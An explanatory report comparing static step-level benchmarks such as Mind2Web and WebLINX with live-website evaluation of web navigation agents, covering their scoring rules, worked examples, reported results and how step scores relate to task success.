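# Static step-level benchmarks and live-website evaluation of web navigation agents

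## What web navigation agents do and how they are tested

A web navigation agent is an AI system that carries out tasks in a web browser, following a person's instructions in ordinary language. The agent reads the current page, chooses an action such as a click, reads the resulting page, and repeats this until the task is done. The tasks are mostly everyday errands. *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025), a paper about testing agents on real websites, gives examples such as finding a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on the used-car site CarMax, looking up the economy baggage allowance on Qatar Airways, and making a meme with a frog in the background. Most agents built recently run on large language models, and a growing number use models that take in images as well as text.

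Researchers compare agents using benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A static step-level benchmark consists of saved web pages, and its basic score is the share of steps at which the agent picks the same action as a human demonstrator. In a live-website evaluation, the agent acts on real public websites, and a judge (a person, a rule or another AI model) decides whether it completed the whole task. Developers use both scores to predict how well the agent will serve a user on the real web, but the two can lead to different predictions.

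### One task, step by step

*GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded* (Zheng, Gou and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent built on GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images. To explain how the agent works, the paper uses the task "Rent a truck with the lowest rate" on a vehicle rental site. The example covers a single step, a click on a button labelled "Find Your Truck".

| Step | What the page shows | Element | Operation | Value |
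|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An empty search form | Text box for city or zip code | Type | 08817 |
| 2 | The form with the zip code filled in | List of pick-up times | Select | 02:30 PM |
| 3 | The completed form | "Find Your Truck" button | Click | none |
| 4 | A new page listing trucks and their rates | "Select Truck" button beside the 12-foot truck at $19.99 a day | Click | none |

Each action consists of an element on the page, the operation the agent performs on it, and a value, which is any extra input the operation needs. *Mind2Web* (Deng, Gu and colleagues, 2023), which introduced one of the main static benchmarks, reduces all actions to three operations: Click, Type and Select Option. It counts hovering over an element or pressing Enter as a Click, and only Type and Select Option take a value.

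The first three steps are form-filling. Step 4 requires the agent to understand the instruction, because it must compare the rates and may have to scroll to find them all. If the site also charges by the mile, "lowest rate" could reasonably mean the lowest daily rate or the lowest total cost, which may belong to different trucks. Real forms also have more fields than this one, such as dates and a drop-off place. The human demonstrations in Mind2Web average 7.3 actions per task, and some have well over ten.

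Zheng and colleagues write the loop as two short equations. In the first, the agent chooses its next action:

aₜ = π(sₜ, T, {a₁, …, aₜ₋₁})

Here T is the task, sₜ is what the agent observes at step t, the list in braces holds the actions taken so far, and π (the "policy") is whatever procedure the agent uses to turn all this into an action. In the second, the website S produces the next thing to observe:

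sₜ₊₁ = S(aₜ)

Each page depends on the agent's previous actions. If the agent types the wrong zip code at step 1, it will see the wrong trucks at step 4.

Sager, Meyer and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use*, distinguish the state of the environment from the agent's observation, which shows only part of that state. On the rental site, for example, the state includes the full stock of vehicles, but the agent observes only the trucks on its screen. They call the sequence of observations and actions a trajectory, which ends when the agent has fulfilled the instruction or reached a limit on the number of steps.

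During a run, the agent itself usually also decides whether the instruction has been fulfilled. *How do Visual Attributes Influence Web Agents?* (2026) gives its agents actions such as clicking, typing, scrolling and waiting five seconds for the page to change, along with two ways to stop. The agent can declare the task finished, or hand it back to the user as unsolvable or in need of help. An agent that declares success at the list of trucks, before choosing one, has not completed the task even though all its clicks were correct.

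### Why choosing an element is hard

An agent can receive a page as HTML, the code from which a browser builds the page, or as a screenshot. Many agents use both.

The browser turns the HTML into a tree called the Document Object Model, or DOM. The page is the root, a form is a branch, the "Find Your Truck" button is a branch of the form, and the words on the button may be a branch of the button. Each of these nodes is an element. A person looking at the rental page sees perhaps a dozen things worth clicking, but the tree also contains menus, footers, containers used only for layout, and links to parts of the site unrelated to trucks.

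The pages in Mind2Web come from real websites and have 1,135 elements on average. Early test environments had far simpler pages, averaging 28 elements in MiniWoB++, a set of artificial mini-websites, and 38 in WebShop, a simplified online shop. At step 3 of the truck task, the agent has to pick one button out of more than a thousand candidates, and every other step requires a similar choice.

The length of a page's HTML is one obstacle. Language models process text in small chunks called tokens, and the cost of running them grows with the number of tokens. Zheng and colleagues cite a page with 423 elements whose HTML comes to 186,490 tokens, against 1,445 for a screenshot of the same page. The HTML also omits what the page's images show. To shorten the input, Deng and colleagues first deleted elements that were invisible or carried little meaning, which cut the average to 580 per page. A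 small language model then ranked the remaining elements by how well they fitted the task, and a larger model chose among the top 50. The larger model cannot choose the right element if the small one ranks it below the top 50.

Ambiguity is the other obstacle, and shortening the list does not remove it. A truck rental page may have an identically worded "Select Truck" button for each vehicle. Zheng and colleagues show a page with three "Schedule" buttons whose HTML is identical, so an agent choosing from text descriptions cannot tell them apart. Other elements contain no text because their label is in a neighbouring element.

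A screenshot shows which button belongs to which truck, but it doesn't list the page's elements, so the agent needs a way to turn its choice into a click. Researchers call this step grounding. In Zheng and colleagues' system, the model first writes out its intended action ("Move the cursor over the 'Find Your Truck' button and perform a click"), and a second stage finds the matching element in the page. The operation and the value are fairly easy to extract from such a sentence, and most of the difficulty is in finding the element.

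Some agents click on a point on the screen without using the element tree. *MolmoWeb*, a paper from the Allen Institute for AI, gives the example of a request for the cheapest nonstop flights from Seattle to Tokyo. The agent receives the instruction, the current screenshot and its past actions. It writes a short thought (it has entered Seattle and now needs the destination), then outputs a click at a pair of coordinates. It never names an element, which matters for tests that score the element an agent names.

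### Three places to test an agent

Researchers test agents on saved pages, in sandboxes and on live websites, but they do not label these settings consistently. *WebRetriever* (2026) uses "offline" for both saved pages and sandboxes. *SkillShift-Bench* (2026) lists WebLINX as a live benchmark, while *WebRetriever* describes it as a test on saved HTML. *WebForge* (2026) classes Mind2Web as a real-website benchmark while noting that it uses cached copies. The labels are less useful than knowing whether the site responds to the agent's actions and who controls the site.

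Mind2Web and WebLINX test agents on saved pages, which do not respond to actions. A person carries out each task once on the real site while a tool records every action and saves every page, including its DOM tree. The agent then receives one of these snapshots, along with the task and the person's earlier actions, and predicts the next action. For the truck task, the agent might receive the completed form from step 3 and answer "click Find Your Truck". The scorer compares that answer with the person's action, called the reference action, and moves on to the next snapshot whether or not the two match.

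Of the two equations, the test keeps the first and discards the second. The next page and the history of past actions both come from the recording, so the agent cannot explore, go back, or be affected by its own mistakes. If it gets the zip code wrong at step 1, the form it receives at step 2 still has the right one. The advantage is that the pages, the history and the correct answers are the same for every agent, and will still be the same in five years.

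A sandbox is a website that the tester runs. The best-known example is WebArena. *ScaleCUA* (2025) describes it as using open-source website code and databases to run working sites on the tester's own machines, including a shop, a forum and a map service. The agent can do whatever a visitor could, including going to the wrong page and recovering. The tester keeps the software, contents and starting point the same, and resets the site between runs.

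Sandbox tests judge whether the agent completed the whole task, and a program can often check this because the tester knows what is in the database. On a sandboxed truck rental site, for example, the tester would have set the prices and would know which truck was cheapest. Sandboxes are less realistic than live websites. Someone has to build each site, so there are few of them, and *WebForge* notes that they are unusually clean, with no pop-ups, cookie notices or network delays. An agent tested only on such sites may seem more reliable than it is.

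In live evaluation, the agent works on the public website, as a user would. WebVoyager and Online-Mind2Web are the live benchmarks that appear most often. Zheng and colleagues built a tool for such tests that passes each page to the agent and converts the agent's answer into a real browser event. A judge scores the outcome of the whole task, whichever route the agent takes.

Little stays fixed on a live site except the wording of the task, and sometimes that has to change too. Zheng and colleagues had to rewrite tasks that depended on dates, such as flight searches, so that they still made sense on the day of the test. *TimeWarp* (2026) lists things the tester cannot control, including content that changes without notice and CAPTCHAs and other defences against automated visitors. When content changes, an answer that was correct when someone wrote the task may be wrong a month later. For example,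 a truck rental company can change its prices so that a different truck becomes the right answer.

Testers should also keep agents from taking certain actions on a live site. Zheng and colleagues excluded tasks that required logging in, and a person watched each run to stop the agent from placing an order or changing a user's profile. Under those rules, the truck task would have to end before the agent made a reservation. The agent can make the final click on a saved page or in a sandbox, because no company receives the reservation.

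Researchers who agree on most of these facts still disagree about whether to test agents on live websites. *WebCoach* (2025) chose live sites because real users face changing content, login barriers and shifting layouts. *ScaleCUA* chose locally run sites instead, arguing that even careful updating of live tasks makes comparisons unfair. *ShopGym* (2026) describes earlier work as pursuing two goals, broad coverage of real websites and reproducible environments in which an agent can act. *WebForge* adds scale as a third goal and argues that all three are hard to achieve together.

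A user who asks an agent to find the cheapest truck cares mostly about whether it succeeds. Suppose one agent predicts a typical person's next click very well but cannot recover from its first mistake, while another takes unusual routes but usually finishes the task. A test on saved pages would favour the first agent, though the second would serve the user better. Deng and colleagues acknowledged part of this problem when they released Mind2Web, noting that a task often has several valid paths and that a test built on one recorded path marks the others as failures. A live test would credit the second agent for finishing, provided that the site did not block it and the judge correctly identified the cheapest truck.

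## How Mind2Web and WebLINX score a predicted action

In a static benchmark, the correct answer at each step is the action one person took on the site while being recorded. An agent's score therefore depends partly on how the researchers collected and cleaned the recordings.

### Recording the Mind2Web tasks

Deng and colleagues divided five broad domains (travel, shopping, service, entertainment and information) into 31 narrower ones and chose three to five sites popular in the United States for each, 137 in all. Paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk proposed tasks for these sites and carried them out. The researchers showed the workers sample tasks written by ChatGPT for inspiration and rejected proposals too similar to these samples. They asked for tasks stated as goals, such as finding out tomorrow's weather in New York, rather than as step-by-step directions.

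Each worker first practised the task on the site, closing any pop-ups, then returned to the homepage and started recording. The recording tool split every step in two. When the worker clicked on an element, the tool highlighted it but blocked the click. The worker then picked an operation from a menu, and the tool performed it in the browser. The menu included "Click (Fake)", which the tool recorded as an ordinary click but did not perform, so that workers wouldn't post real comments or book real appointments.

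Besides the pages, the tool saved a log of the network traffic, which might later allow someone to replay parts of a site. Deng and colleagues then checked all 2,411 recordings by hand. They threw out 61, leaving 2,350 tasks, then reworded the task description in 390 of these and removed surplus steps from 187. They also made similar tasks end at the same point. For example, if the task was to find an item, the recording might stop at the search results.

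Mind2Web's recordings are tidier than real browsing because Deng and colleagues deliberately left out pop-ups and CAPTCHAs, which would have made scoring ambiguous. They acknowledged that both are a significant part of the real web.

They used 1,009 of the tasks for training and divided the others into three test splits, according to how unfamiliar the tasks would be to an agent trained on the first group:

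- The cross-task split has 252 new tasks on sites that also appear in the training data.
- The cross-website split has 177 tasks on new sites in familiar domains.
- The cross-domain split has 912 tasks from the information and service domains, which the training data leaves out entirely.

For a model that has never trained on Mind2Web, these are just three sets of tasks.

### Scoring one step by hand

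Mind2Web scores each step independently and always gives the agent the demonstrator's earlier actions, called the reference history, instead of the agent's own.

Mind2Web uses four scores. The first, element accuracy, is the share of steps at which the agent chose an acceptable element. A step can have more than one acceptable element because a button often contains a separate piece of text, and clicking on either has the same effect. The scoring program starts from the element the worker chose, finds the nearest clickable element at or above it in the page's tree, and accepts that element and everything visible inside its borders. Deng and colleagues checked 100 cases by hand and found the rule sound. The rule doesn't cover a second button elsewhere on the page that leads to the same place.

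The second score, operation F1, compares the predicted operation and its value with the reference, word by word. If p is the share of predicted words that appear in the reference and r is the share of reference words that appear in the prediction, then

F1 = 2pr / (p + r)

For a click, which has no value, F1 is either 1 or 0. The third score, step success rate, is the share of steps at which both the element and the whole operation are right. The fourth, task success rate, is the share of tasks in which every step succeeded.

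Take step 2 of the truck task, where the demonstrator selected 02:30 PM from the list of pick-up times. Here is how four possible answers would score:

| Agent's answer | Element accuracy | Operation F1 | Step success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Select "02:30 PM" in the pick-up list | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Select "02:00 PM" in the pick-up list | 1 | 0.67 | No |
| Click on the pick-up list | 1 | 0 | No |
| Select "02:30 PM" in a drop-off list | 0 | 1 | No |

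In the second row, the prediction "SELECT 02:00 PM" and the reference "SELECT 02:30 PM" have three words each and share two, so p, r and F1 for the operation are all 2/3, even though the agent chose the wrong time. The third answer might be a reasonable way to open the list on a real site, but its operation score is zero because the recorded action was a selection.

If the agent gets this step wrong and the other three steps of the task right, its step success is 75% and it fails the task.

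Mind2Web averages step-level scores within each task and then across tasks, so a step in a short task counts for more than a step in a long one. If an agent gets both steps right in a two-step task and five out of ten in a longer one, its reported step success is 75%, the average of 100% and 50%, although it got only 7 of 12 steps (58%) right.

### The original results

Deng and colleagues also built an agent, MindAct, which uses the two-stage method of shortlisting elements and then choosing one. The larger model answers a series of multiple-choice questions, each with up to five elements from the shortlist and a "none of the above" option, until one element is left or it has rejected them all. The shortlist of 50 contained a correct element at 88.9% of steps in the cross-task split and at about 85% to 86% in the other two. At the remaining steps, roughly 11% to 15% depending on the split,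 the larger model had no correct element to choose.

The table gives the results from 2023, in per cent. Deng and colleagues fine-tuned Flan-T5, a family of open language models from Google, by training it further on Mind2Web's training tasks. They gave the two OpenAI models only three worked examples.

| Model in MindAct | Step success, cross-task | Step success, cross-website | Step success, cross-domain | Task success, cross-task |
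|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 XL, fine-tuned | 52.0 | 38.9 | 39.6 | 5.2 |
| Flan-T5 Large, fine-tuned | 50.3 | 35.3 | 37.3 | 7.1 |
| GPT-4 | 36.2 | 30.1 | 26.4 | 2.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 17.4 | 16.2 | 18.6 | 0.8 |

The best agent in Mind2Web got about half the steps right and completed about one task in twenty. Step success fell by more than ten percentage points on unfamiliar sites, and was about the same whether or not the domain was also unfamiliar. Deng and colleagues concluded that the difficulty came mainly from the variety of site designs.

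The task success figures are based on very few completed tasks. Of the 252 tasks in the cross-task split, Flan-T5 XL completed 13 (5.2%) and Flan-T5 Large completed 18 (7.1%). Flan-T5 XL has the higher step success, and a gap of five tasks is too small to say which model is better. To save money, Deng and colleagues ran GPT-4 on only 50 tasks per split, so its 2.0% task success is one completed task. On the same 50 cross-task tasks, Flan-T5 XL scored 47.9% for step success, still well ahead of GPT-4.

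Part of fine-tuned Flan-T5 XL's lead over GPT-4 may come from the format of the test. Inspect Evals, a collection of ready-made tests from the UK's AI Security Institute, includes a new implementation of Mind2Web. In this version, GPT-4 reached 41.7% step success on the cross-task split, which is higher than the original figure but still below fine-tuned Flan-T5 XL. The implementation's developer cautioned that the unusual multiple-choice format may favour models trained on it and understate what general-purpose models can do. In the same run, GPT-4o mini picked the right element more often than GPT-3.5 (42.9% against 30.5%) but had a much lower operation F1 (31.3% against 49.2%) and slightly lower step success, so it helps to report element and operation scores separately.

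### Answering "click" every time

Operation F1 has a weakness that anyone comparing agents on it should know about. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Ponder & Press*, tested an agent in which one model decides what to do and another finds the element in a screenshot. They then replaced every operation the first model chose with CLICK and left the choice of element alone. With GPT-4o as the first model, the results on the cross-task split were as follows:

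| Who chooses the operation | Element accuracy | Operation F1 | Step success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 42.8% | 72.6% | 37.0% |
| Nobody: always CLICK | 42.8% | 83.5% | 32.7% |

Operation F1 rose by eleven points on one split when the agent predicted the same operation at every step. This constant answer scored 80.8% and 83.8% on the other two splits.

Most actions people take on a website are clicks, and Mind2Web also records hovering and pressing Enter as clicks. An agent that always answers CLICK gets an operation F1 of 1 at every click step and 0 at every other step, so its average equals the share of clicks in the test, a little over four fifths. The best operation F1 that Deng and colleagues reported for MindAct on the cross-task split was 76.8%, lower than the score from always answering CLICK on a somewhat smaller version of the same split. The original fine-tuned models may therefore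 have been no better at choosing operations than a program that never reads the page.

Wang and colleagues moved operation F1 to their appendix and argued that researchers should rely on step success. Step success is a better measure because an agent that always clicks fails every step that needs typing or selecting, but the penalty in their test was only about four points. Step success mostly tests clicking, so an agent that could not type at all might score only slightly lower than one that could. The difference would be much larger on whole tasks. An agent that only clicks could never complete the truck task, because two of its four steps need a value.

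### WebLINX and the scoring of a conversation

Mind2Web gives the agent one instruction at the start, while in *WebLINX* (Lù, Kasner and Reddy, 2024) the user keeps talking to the agent. WebLINX contains 2,337 demonstrations on 155 websites, which eight trained annotators recorded in pairs. In each pair, an instructor made requests in a chat window, and a navigator controlled the browser and replied. In a typical recording, the two exchange greetings, the instructor asks the navigator to open an encyclopedia site, the navigator agrees and opens it, and the instructor then asks for a search on biotechnology.

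A WebLINX demonstration averages 43 turns, but this isn't comparable with Mind2Web's average of 7.3 actions, because turns include chat messages from both people and small actions such as copying, pasting and switching tabs.

WebLINX uses 969 demonstrations for training, 100 for validation, and 100 for testing on familiar kinds of site. Its main results come from four other test sets, which cover new websites, new categories of site, new geographic regions, and conversations in which the instructor couldn't see the navigator's screen.

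WebLINX rejects task success as a metric because the goal emerges over the conversation, as the instructor reacts to what the navigator has done, whereas in Mind2Web it is fixed before the first click. WebLINX therefore has no single final state to check, and the instructor in a recording cannot react to an agent. Instead, it scores each turn by its similarity to the recorded one, a method common in research on dialogue systems.

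The agent's output at each turn has an intent, such as clicking or speaking, and one or more arguments, such as an element or a message. Intent match is 1 if the agent's intent is the same as the navigator's and 0 otherwise. If it is 0, the whole turn scores 0. If it is 1, the score depends on the arguments:

| Intent | Arguments | Turn score |
|---|---|---|
| Click or submit | An element | IoU |
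| Say | A message | chrF |
| Load | A web address | URL F1 |
| Type text | An element and some text | IoU × chrF |

IoU, or intersection over union, is the area shared by two elements' rectangles on the screen divided by the total area the rectangles cover. The text measure, chrF, is an F1 score on runs of one to six characters, so it rewards similar spelling even when whole words differ. URL F1 splits each address at the slashes and compares the pieces. If the navigator opened kayak.co.in/flights and the agent opens kayak.co.in, everything the agent predicted is right but half of the reference is missing, so the score is 0.67.

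The overall score is the average over all turns, usually multiplied by 100. Each turn counts equally, unlike in Mind2Web.

Suppose the navigator clicked the "Find Your Truck" button, which is 200 pixels wide and 50 high, and the agent chose the text inside it, which is 120 by 20. The shared area is 2,400 square pixels and the combined area is 10,000, so the turn scores 0.24. Both clicks would do the same thing in a browser, and Mind2Web's rule would give the agent full credit. Lù and colleagues deliberately chose WebLINX's score to penalise elements much smaller or larger than the reference.

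Intent match can be even harsher. In the encyclopedia example, the navigator's next action was to click the search box, and the fine-tuned LLaMA-2 models also clicked it. GPT-4V chose the same box but typed "biotechnology" into it without clicking first, as the instructor had asked. It scored 0 because typing is a different intent from clicking.

### "Alright"

Messages are harder to score than clicks, because people can agree to a request in many ways. In one recording, the instructor writes, "Like & Bookmark this listing." The navigator replies, "Alright", while GPT-4V predicted, "Understood. If you need further assistance, just let me know."

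Leaving out spaces, "Alright" has seven characters and GPT-4V's reply has 52. They share five single characters (l, r, i, h and t) but no sequence of two or more. Precision for single characters is therefore 5/52 and recall is 5/7, and both are 0 for sequences of two to six characters. Averaging each over the six lengths and weighting precision and recall equally gives a score of about 0.03 out of 1, even though the polite reply might have suited the instructor well.

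Fine-tuned LLaMA-2, an open model from Meta, predicted "Alright" in this case and received the full score. It had learned the annotators' stock phrases from the training data. The measure penalizes LLaMA-2 just as heavily when it picks the wrong stock phrase. In another recording, the navigator says "Alright." and the model predicts "Okay.", which shares only the full stop.

On the four harder WebLINX test sets, the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 scored 25.2 overall after fine-tuning, while GPT-4V, which had no training on WebLINX, scored 10.4. A fine-tuned model with 2.7 billion parameters scored 25.0. On familiar kinds of site, LLaMA-2 scored 37.0 and GPT-4V scored 12.9.

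GPT-4V scored poorly on messages mostly because it rarely chose to send one. At turns where the navigator sent a message, LLaMA-2 also chose to do so 99.9% of the time, and GPT-4V only 13% of the time. The navigators often acknowledged a request before acting on it, and GPT-4V had no information about this habit. It probably went straight to the action in many of these cases and scored 0 each time. When the navigator typed text into the page, the two models had similar text similarity scores, 34.9 for LLaMA-2 and 33.1 for GPT-4V.

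Differences in style don't explain the whole gap, because GPT-4V also made errors. It clicked on a news story from 3:30 AM when the instructor had asked for the one from 4:15, and typed an email address into a password field. LLaMA-2 got both of these right. It made other mistakes, such as clicking on a heading that did nothing, but across the harder test sets its clicks overlapped with the reference more than GPT-4V's did (20.9 against 13.6).

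Lù and colleagues also measured human performance on their scale. They asked three more annotators to choose the next action at 134 turns, then scored each person against the closest answer from the other people. The original navigators scored 48.1 and the new annotators between 44.8 and 47.6. Under the same lenient rule, LLaMA-2 scored 31.5 and GPT-4V 15.0. Even competent people scored below 50 out of 100, so a score of 25 is closer to human performance than it looks. People would presumably score lower still on the ordinary test, which uses a single reference answer.

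### Limits that the researchers admitted

Deng and colleagues called the valid routes that their scoring rejects "false negatives". They added that their sites were mostly in English and used in the United States, and that Mechanical Turk workers may be more skilled with the web than most people. They called live tests with human assistance "a very promising direction".

WebLINX is more direct about the limits of its recordings: "we cannot meaningfully evaluate the behavior of models on alternative trajectories". Lù and colleagues accepted this so they could train on many real websites without rebuilding them.

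### Who still uses them

*WebRetriever* notes that research has been moving towards live tests, and Mind2Web has a live successor, *Online Mind2Web*, with 300 tasks on 136 popular websites. But researchers still regularly use the static version. Many recent papers use *Multimodal-Mind2Web*, which pairs each saved page with its screenshot, so researchers don't have to load images from a raw download of about 300 gigabytes. Its test splits have 177, 142 and 694 tasks, fewer than the originals.

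*Bel* (November 2026) introduces a way to choose among an agent's candidate actions without further training. It reports element accuracy and step success on all three splits. *Why Generate a Click?* (October 2026) uses the same data as its "offline" test, alongside MiniWoB++ and WebArena, where the agent interacts with sites.

The results in *Bel* and *Why Generate a Click?* are not comparable, although the papers appeared a month apart and use the same benchmark. Both show the agent only a window of the page, positioned to include the correct element, so the agent does not have to scroll. *Bel* keeps all 6,418 steps and counts a step as a failure if the element cannot be shown. The main results in *Why Generate a Click?* leave out 372 such steps. Its list of up to 64 candidates always includes the correct element, whereas MindAct's shortlist missed it in at least one step in nine.

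Other researchers use Mind2Web to test whether agents learn from experience. *LifeMem* (2026) uses the cross-task split and reports task success. *Beyond Self-Reflection* (2026) also reports task success, and specifies that this means getting every annotated step right, without a live browser. In its main experiment, the agent builds its memory on the same tasks it is later tested on, so a score on the "cross-domain" split does not measure performance in an unfamiliar domain.

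*Automating SKILL.md Generation for Computer-Using Agents via Interaction Trajectory Mining* (2026) reports a baseline for Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, without any training on Mind2Web. On the cross-task split, the model chose the right element 33.8% of the time and the right action 28.8% of the time (step success), and completed 9.5% of tasks. Its task success is nearly twice that of the original Flan-T5 XL, but its step success is little more than half as high, so the two papers probably count completed tasks differently.

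Some current uses don't involve scoring at all:

- *WebWorld* (2026) takes Mind2Web's training tasks as seeds from which a language model writes new ones.
- *TeleTune* (2026) extracts general skills from the recordings and gives them to an agent working on live sites, with a reminder that the live site may differ.
- *Region4Web* (2026) uses the snapshots to study where on a page successive actions take place. A later dataset of tasks on live sites stored only web addresses, and its pages have since changed so much that nobody can recover their original structure.

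WebLINX seems to have fewer users. *LineRetriever* (2025), a method for cutting a page down to the lines an agent needs, uses it as one of three test benchmarks because its pages are long and complex. WebLINX pages average 1,775 elements, compared with 1,135 in Mind2Web. The Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB), a collection of tests for models that search and rank text, includes a ranking task built from WebLINX, *WebLINXCandidatesReranking*, with about 21,000 queries. The model sorts a page's elements by how well they fit the current turn but does not choose an action.

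## Why a step score can differ from task success

A step score can understate an agent's ability because the recorded demonstration is often only one of several ways to complete the task. It can also overstate that ability because the agent never has to continue the task after its own mistakes.

### Right actions that count as wrong

*WebCanvas* (Pan, Kong and colleagues, 2024) uses the task of finding top-rated upcoming adventure films on the review site Rotten Tomatoes. A user can start from the homepage or go straight to the page of upcoming films through a search engine. The user can then filter by genre and sort by popularity in either order and get the same list.

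Suppose the demonstrator filtered a list of films by genre and then sorted it, while the agent sorts first. At the filtering step, only a click on "adventure" counts as correct, so the agent's choice is marked wrong. The agent then receives the demonstrator's next page, which already shows only adventure films, and sorts it, which is now correct. It gets one step out of two and fails the task, although on the live site it would have finished in the same number of clicks.

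The loss in step score grows with the number of steps that people can do in any order. Sager and colleagues point out that people can often fill in the fields of a form in any order. If a flawless agent picks at random among the unfilled fields of a four-field form, its chance of matching the demonstrator is 1/4 at the first field, 1/3 at the second, 1/2 at the third and 1 at the last.

| Steps in any order | Average step success | Chance that every step matches |
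|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 50% |
| 3 | 61% | 17% |
| 4 | 52% | 4% |

The last row happens to be very close to the scores of the fine-tuned Flan-T5 XL on Mind2Web's cross-task split (52.0% for steps and 5.2% for tasks). That model made many real mistakes, since its shortlist lacked the right element at about one step in nine. Most people and most agents also work down a form from the top, so the real loss from ordering is smaller than in the table. Still, the two scores alone could not distinguish a model that errs at half its steps from one that makes no errors but completes the steps in no fixed order.

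Other false rejections occur when the agent takes a different route from the demonstrator. *Act2Intention* (2026), a benchmark for phone agents that also compares each action with a reference, acknowledges that an agent may get a mismatch for pressing the phone's own back button where the demonstrator used the one inside the app. Mind2Web's rule for equivalent elements does not cover this kind of case. A step can also fail because the agent words an input differently. If the demonstrator typed "Los Angeles" into a flight search and the agent types "LAX", the step fails, even if the airline's form accepts both.

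Sometimes the agent cannot express the right action in the benchmark's action vocabulary, or the benchmark expects an action that the agent does not have. *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation* (2026) therefore scores only steps whose action exists in both vocabularies, and reports only tasks in which at least 95% of steps qualify. This is fairer to each model, but the scores of two models with different vocabularies may then cover different sets of tasks.

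*OpenCUA* (2025) introduces open models and a static test for agents that operate computers. Its annotators list several valid actions for each step. This should prevent many correct actions from being marked wrong, provided that the annotators think of them. The list cannot help an agent that would have taken a different route, because the test has no saved pages from that route.

### Mistakes without consequences

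Static tests also make agents look better than they are, because the next saved page and the reference history never contain the agent's mistakes. A small calculation shows how much a correct history can hide. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite a case in which a program predicts each item in a sequence from the one before. If it errs with probability ε when given the correct previous item, then over n steps in which it has only its own previous answers it makes, on average,

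n/2 + 1/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)ⁿ⁺¹) / 4ε

mistakes. One sequence that gives exactly this figure is a chain of yes-or-no answers, each of which should copy the last. A slip flips the answer, and every later answer stays wrong until another slip flips it back. With ε at 5%, a test that supplies the correct history finds one mistake in 20 steps. On its own, the program makes about six.

The saved pages are also easier to navigate than live ones because each shows a site that has finished loading, with the pop-ups already closed. On a live site, the same click might open a cookie notice or lead to a message that no trucks are available that day. Mind2Web's cleaned recordings also contain hardly any mistakes, so an agent can get a perfect score without showing that it can recover from one.

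Mind2Web also doesn't require the agent to notice that it has finished. It has no stop action, and each task ends where the recording does. A live agent that completes the task and then keeps clicking may undo its own work, for instance by clearing a filter. Sager and colleagues recommend that every evaluation require a deliberate stop action where feasible. Some newer static tests have moved in this direction. For example, *Why Generate a Click?* also uses GUIAct, a set of recorded web tasks, in a version extended with scrolling and answering.

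### From steps to whole tasks

The simplest way to turn a step score into a prediction about tasks is to assume that errors are independent. An agent that gets 52% of steps right would then complete a seven-step task with probability

0.52⁷ ≈ 0.010

or about 1%. Mind2Web's tasks average 7.3 actions, so Flan-T5 XL should have completed two or three of the 252 cross-task tasks. It completed 13.

The prediction is too low because errors are not spread evenly. Deng and colleagues found that step success varied considerably between sites. Suppose every task has seven steps, and an agent gets 80% of steps right in a fifth of the tasks and 45% in the rest. Its average step success is still 52%, but it would complete 21% of the easier tasks and 0.4% of the harder ones, or 4.5% overall. Differences in task length also raise the completion rate. If half the tasks had three steps and half had eleven,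 an agent with 52% step success on all of them would complete 7%.

Two agents with the same step success can have different task success because one concentrates its errors in fewer tasks. For tasks of a given length, this can raise the share completed but never lower it. If steps within a task succeed independently, the chance of completing a seven-step task is the seventh power of its step success rate, and the average of these seventh powers is never smaller than the seventh power of the average rate.

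Compounding also magnifies small differences in step success. Over ten independent steps, an agent with 90% step success completes 35% of tasks, and one with 95% completes 60%. *UItron* (2025), a paper on an agent for graphical interfaces, reports that the agents it compares have similar step success but clearly different task success on saved data, and attributes this to accumulated errors.

### The one guarantee

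Sager and colleagues call static task success a lower bound on an agent's true success. The claim can be proved, but only under certain conditions. Let a₁\*, …, aₙ\* be the demonstrator's actions and s₁\*, …, sₙ\* the pages on which they were taken. If the agent matches every step, then for every t from 1 to n

π(sₜ\*, T, {a₁\*, …, aₜ₋₁\*}) = aₜ\*

where π is the agent's procedure for choosing an action and T is the task. Suppose that the agent is deterministic, meaning that it always gives the same answer to the same input, and that the site has not changed since the recording.

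1. On the live site, the agent starts at s₁\* with an empty history. It had the same input in the static test, so it takes action a₁\*.
2. The site behaves as it did for the demonstrator and returns s₂\*.
3. The agent now has the page s₂\* and the history {a₁\*}, which is again its input from the static test, so it takes a₂\*.
4. The same reasoning applies at each later step, until the agent has taken aₙ\* and reached the demonstrator's final page.

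If the demonstrator really completed the task, and the agent stops there, the agent has completed it too.

Many agents choose actions partly at random. For them the result holds on average, because the probability of matching every step in the static test equals the probability of following the demonstrator's whole path live. The two probabilities differ slightly when the scorer accepts an equivalent element, since the agent's live history then differs slightly from the recorded one. The condition on the site is harder to meet, because a cookie notice or a redesigned menu can violate it.

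Even when matching every reference step guarantees success, an agent can succeed without matching them all. For example, an agent that always sorts before filtering could score zero on a set of tasks whose reference steps filter first, yet complete all of them on the live websites.

Zheng et al. and Pan et al. both report a second version of static task success that allows one wrong step. Passing this version does not guarantee that the agent would complete the task. An agent that types the wrong zip code and gets the other three steps of the truck task right would pass, but on the live site it would choose a truck in the wrong town.

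Step success sets neither an upper nor a lower limit on task success. An agent that reaches every goal by an unusual route can have step success near zero and live success near 100%. An agent that gets the first nine steps of every ten-step task right but always chooses the wrong item at the last step would have 90% step success and complete no tasks. Sager and colleagues make the related point that one error in a long task can have serious consequences but barely change the step score.

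### How two agents can change places

A simple model shows how a static test can rank two agents in the wrong order. Let q be the probability that an agent's action is valid, meaning it moves the task forward, and let m be the probability that a valid action matches the demonstrator's. The expected step score is q × m. If the agent cannot recover from errors, its chance of completing an n-step task on a live site is qⁿ, which does not depend on m.

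The numbers below are invented for illustration. The tasks have five steps, and q and m are the same at every step.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Valid actions (q) | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Valid actions that match the reference (m) | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Step score (q × m) | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| Static task success | 2% | 5% |
| Live task success, no recovery | 59% | 8% |

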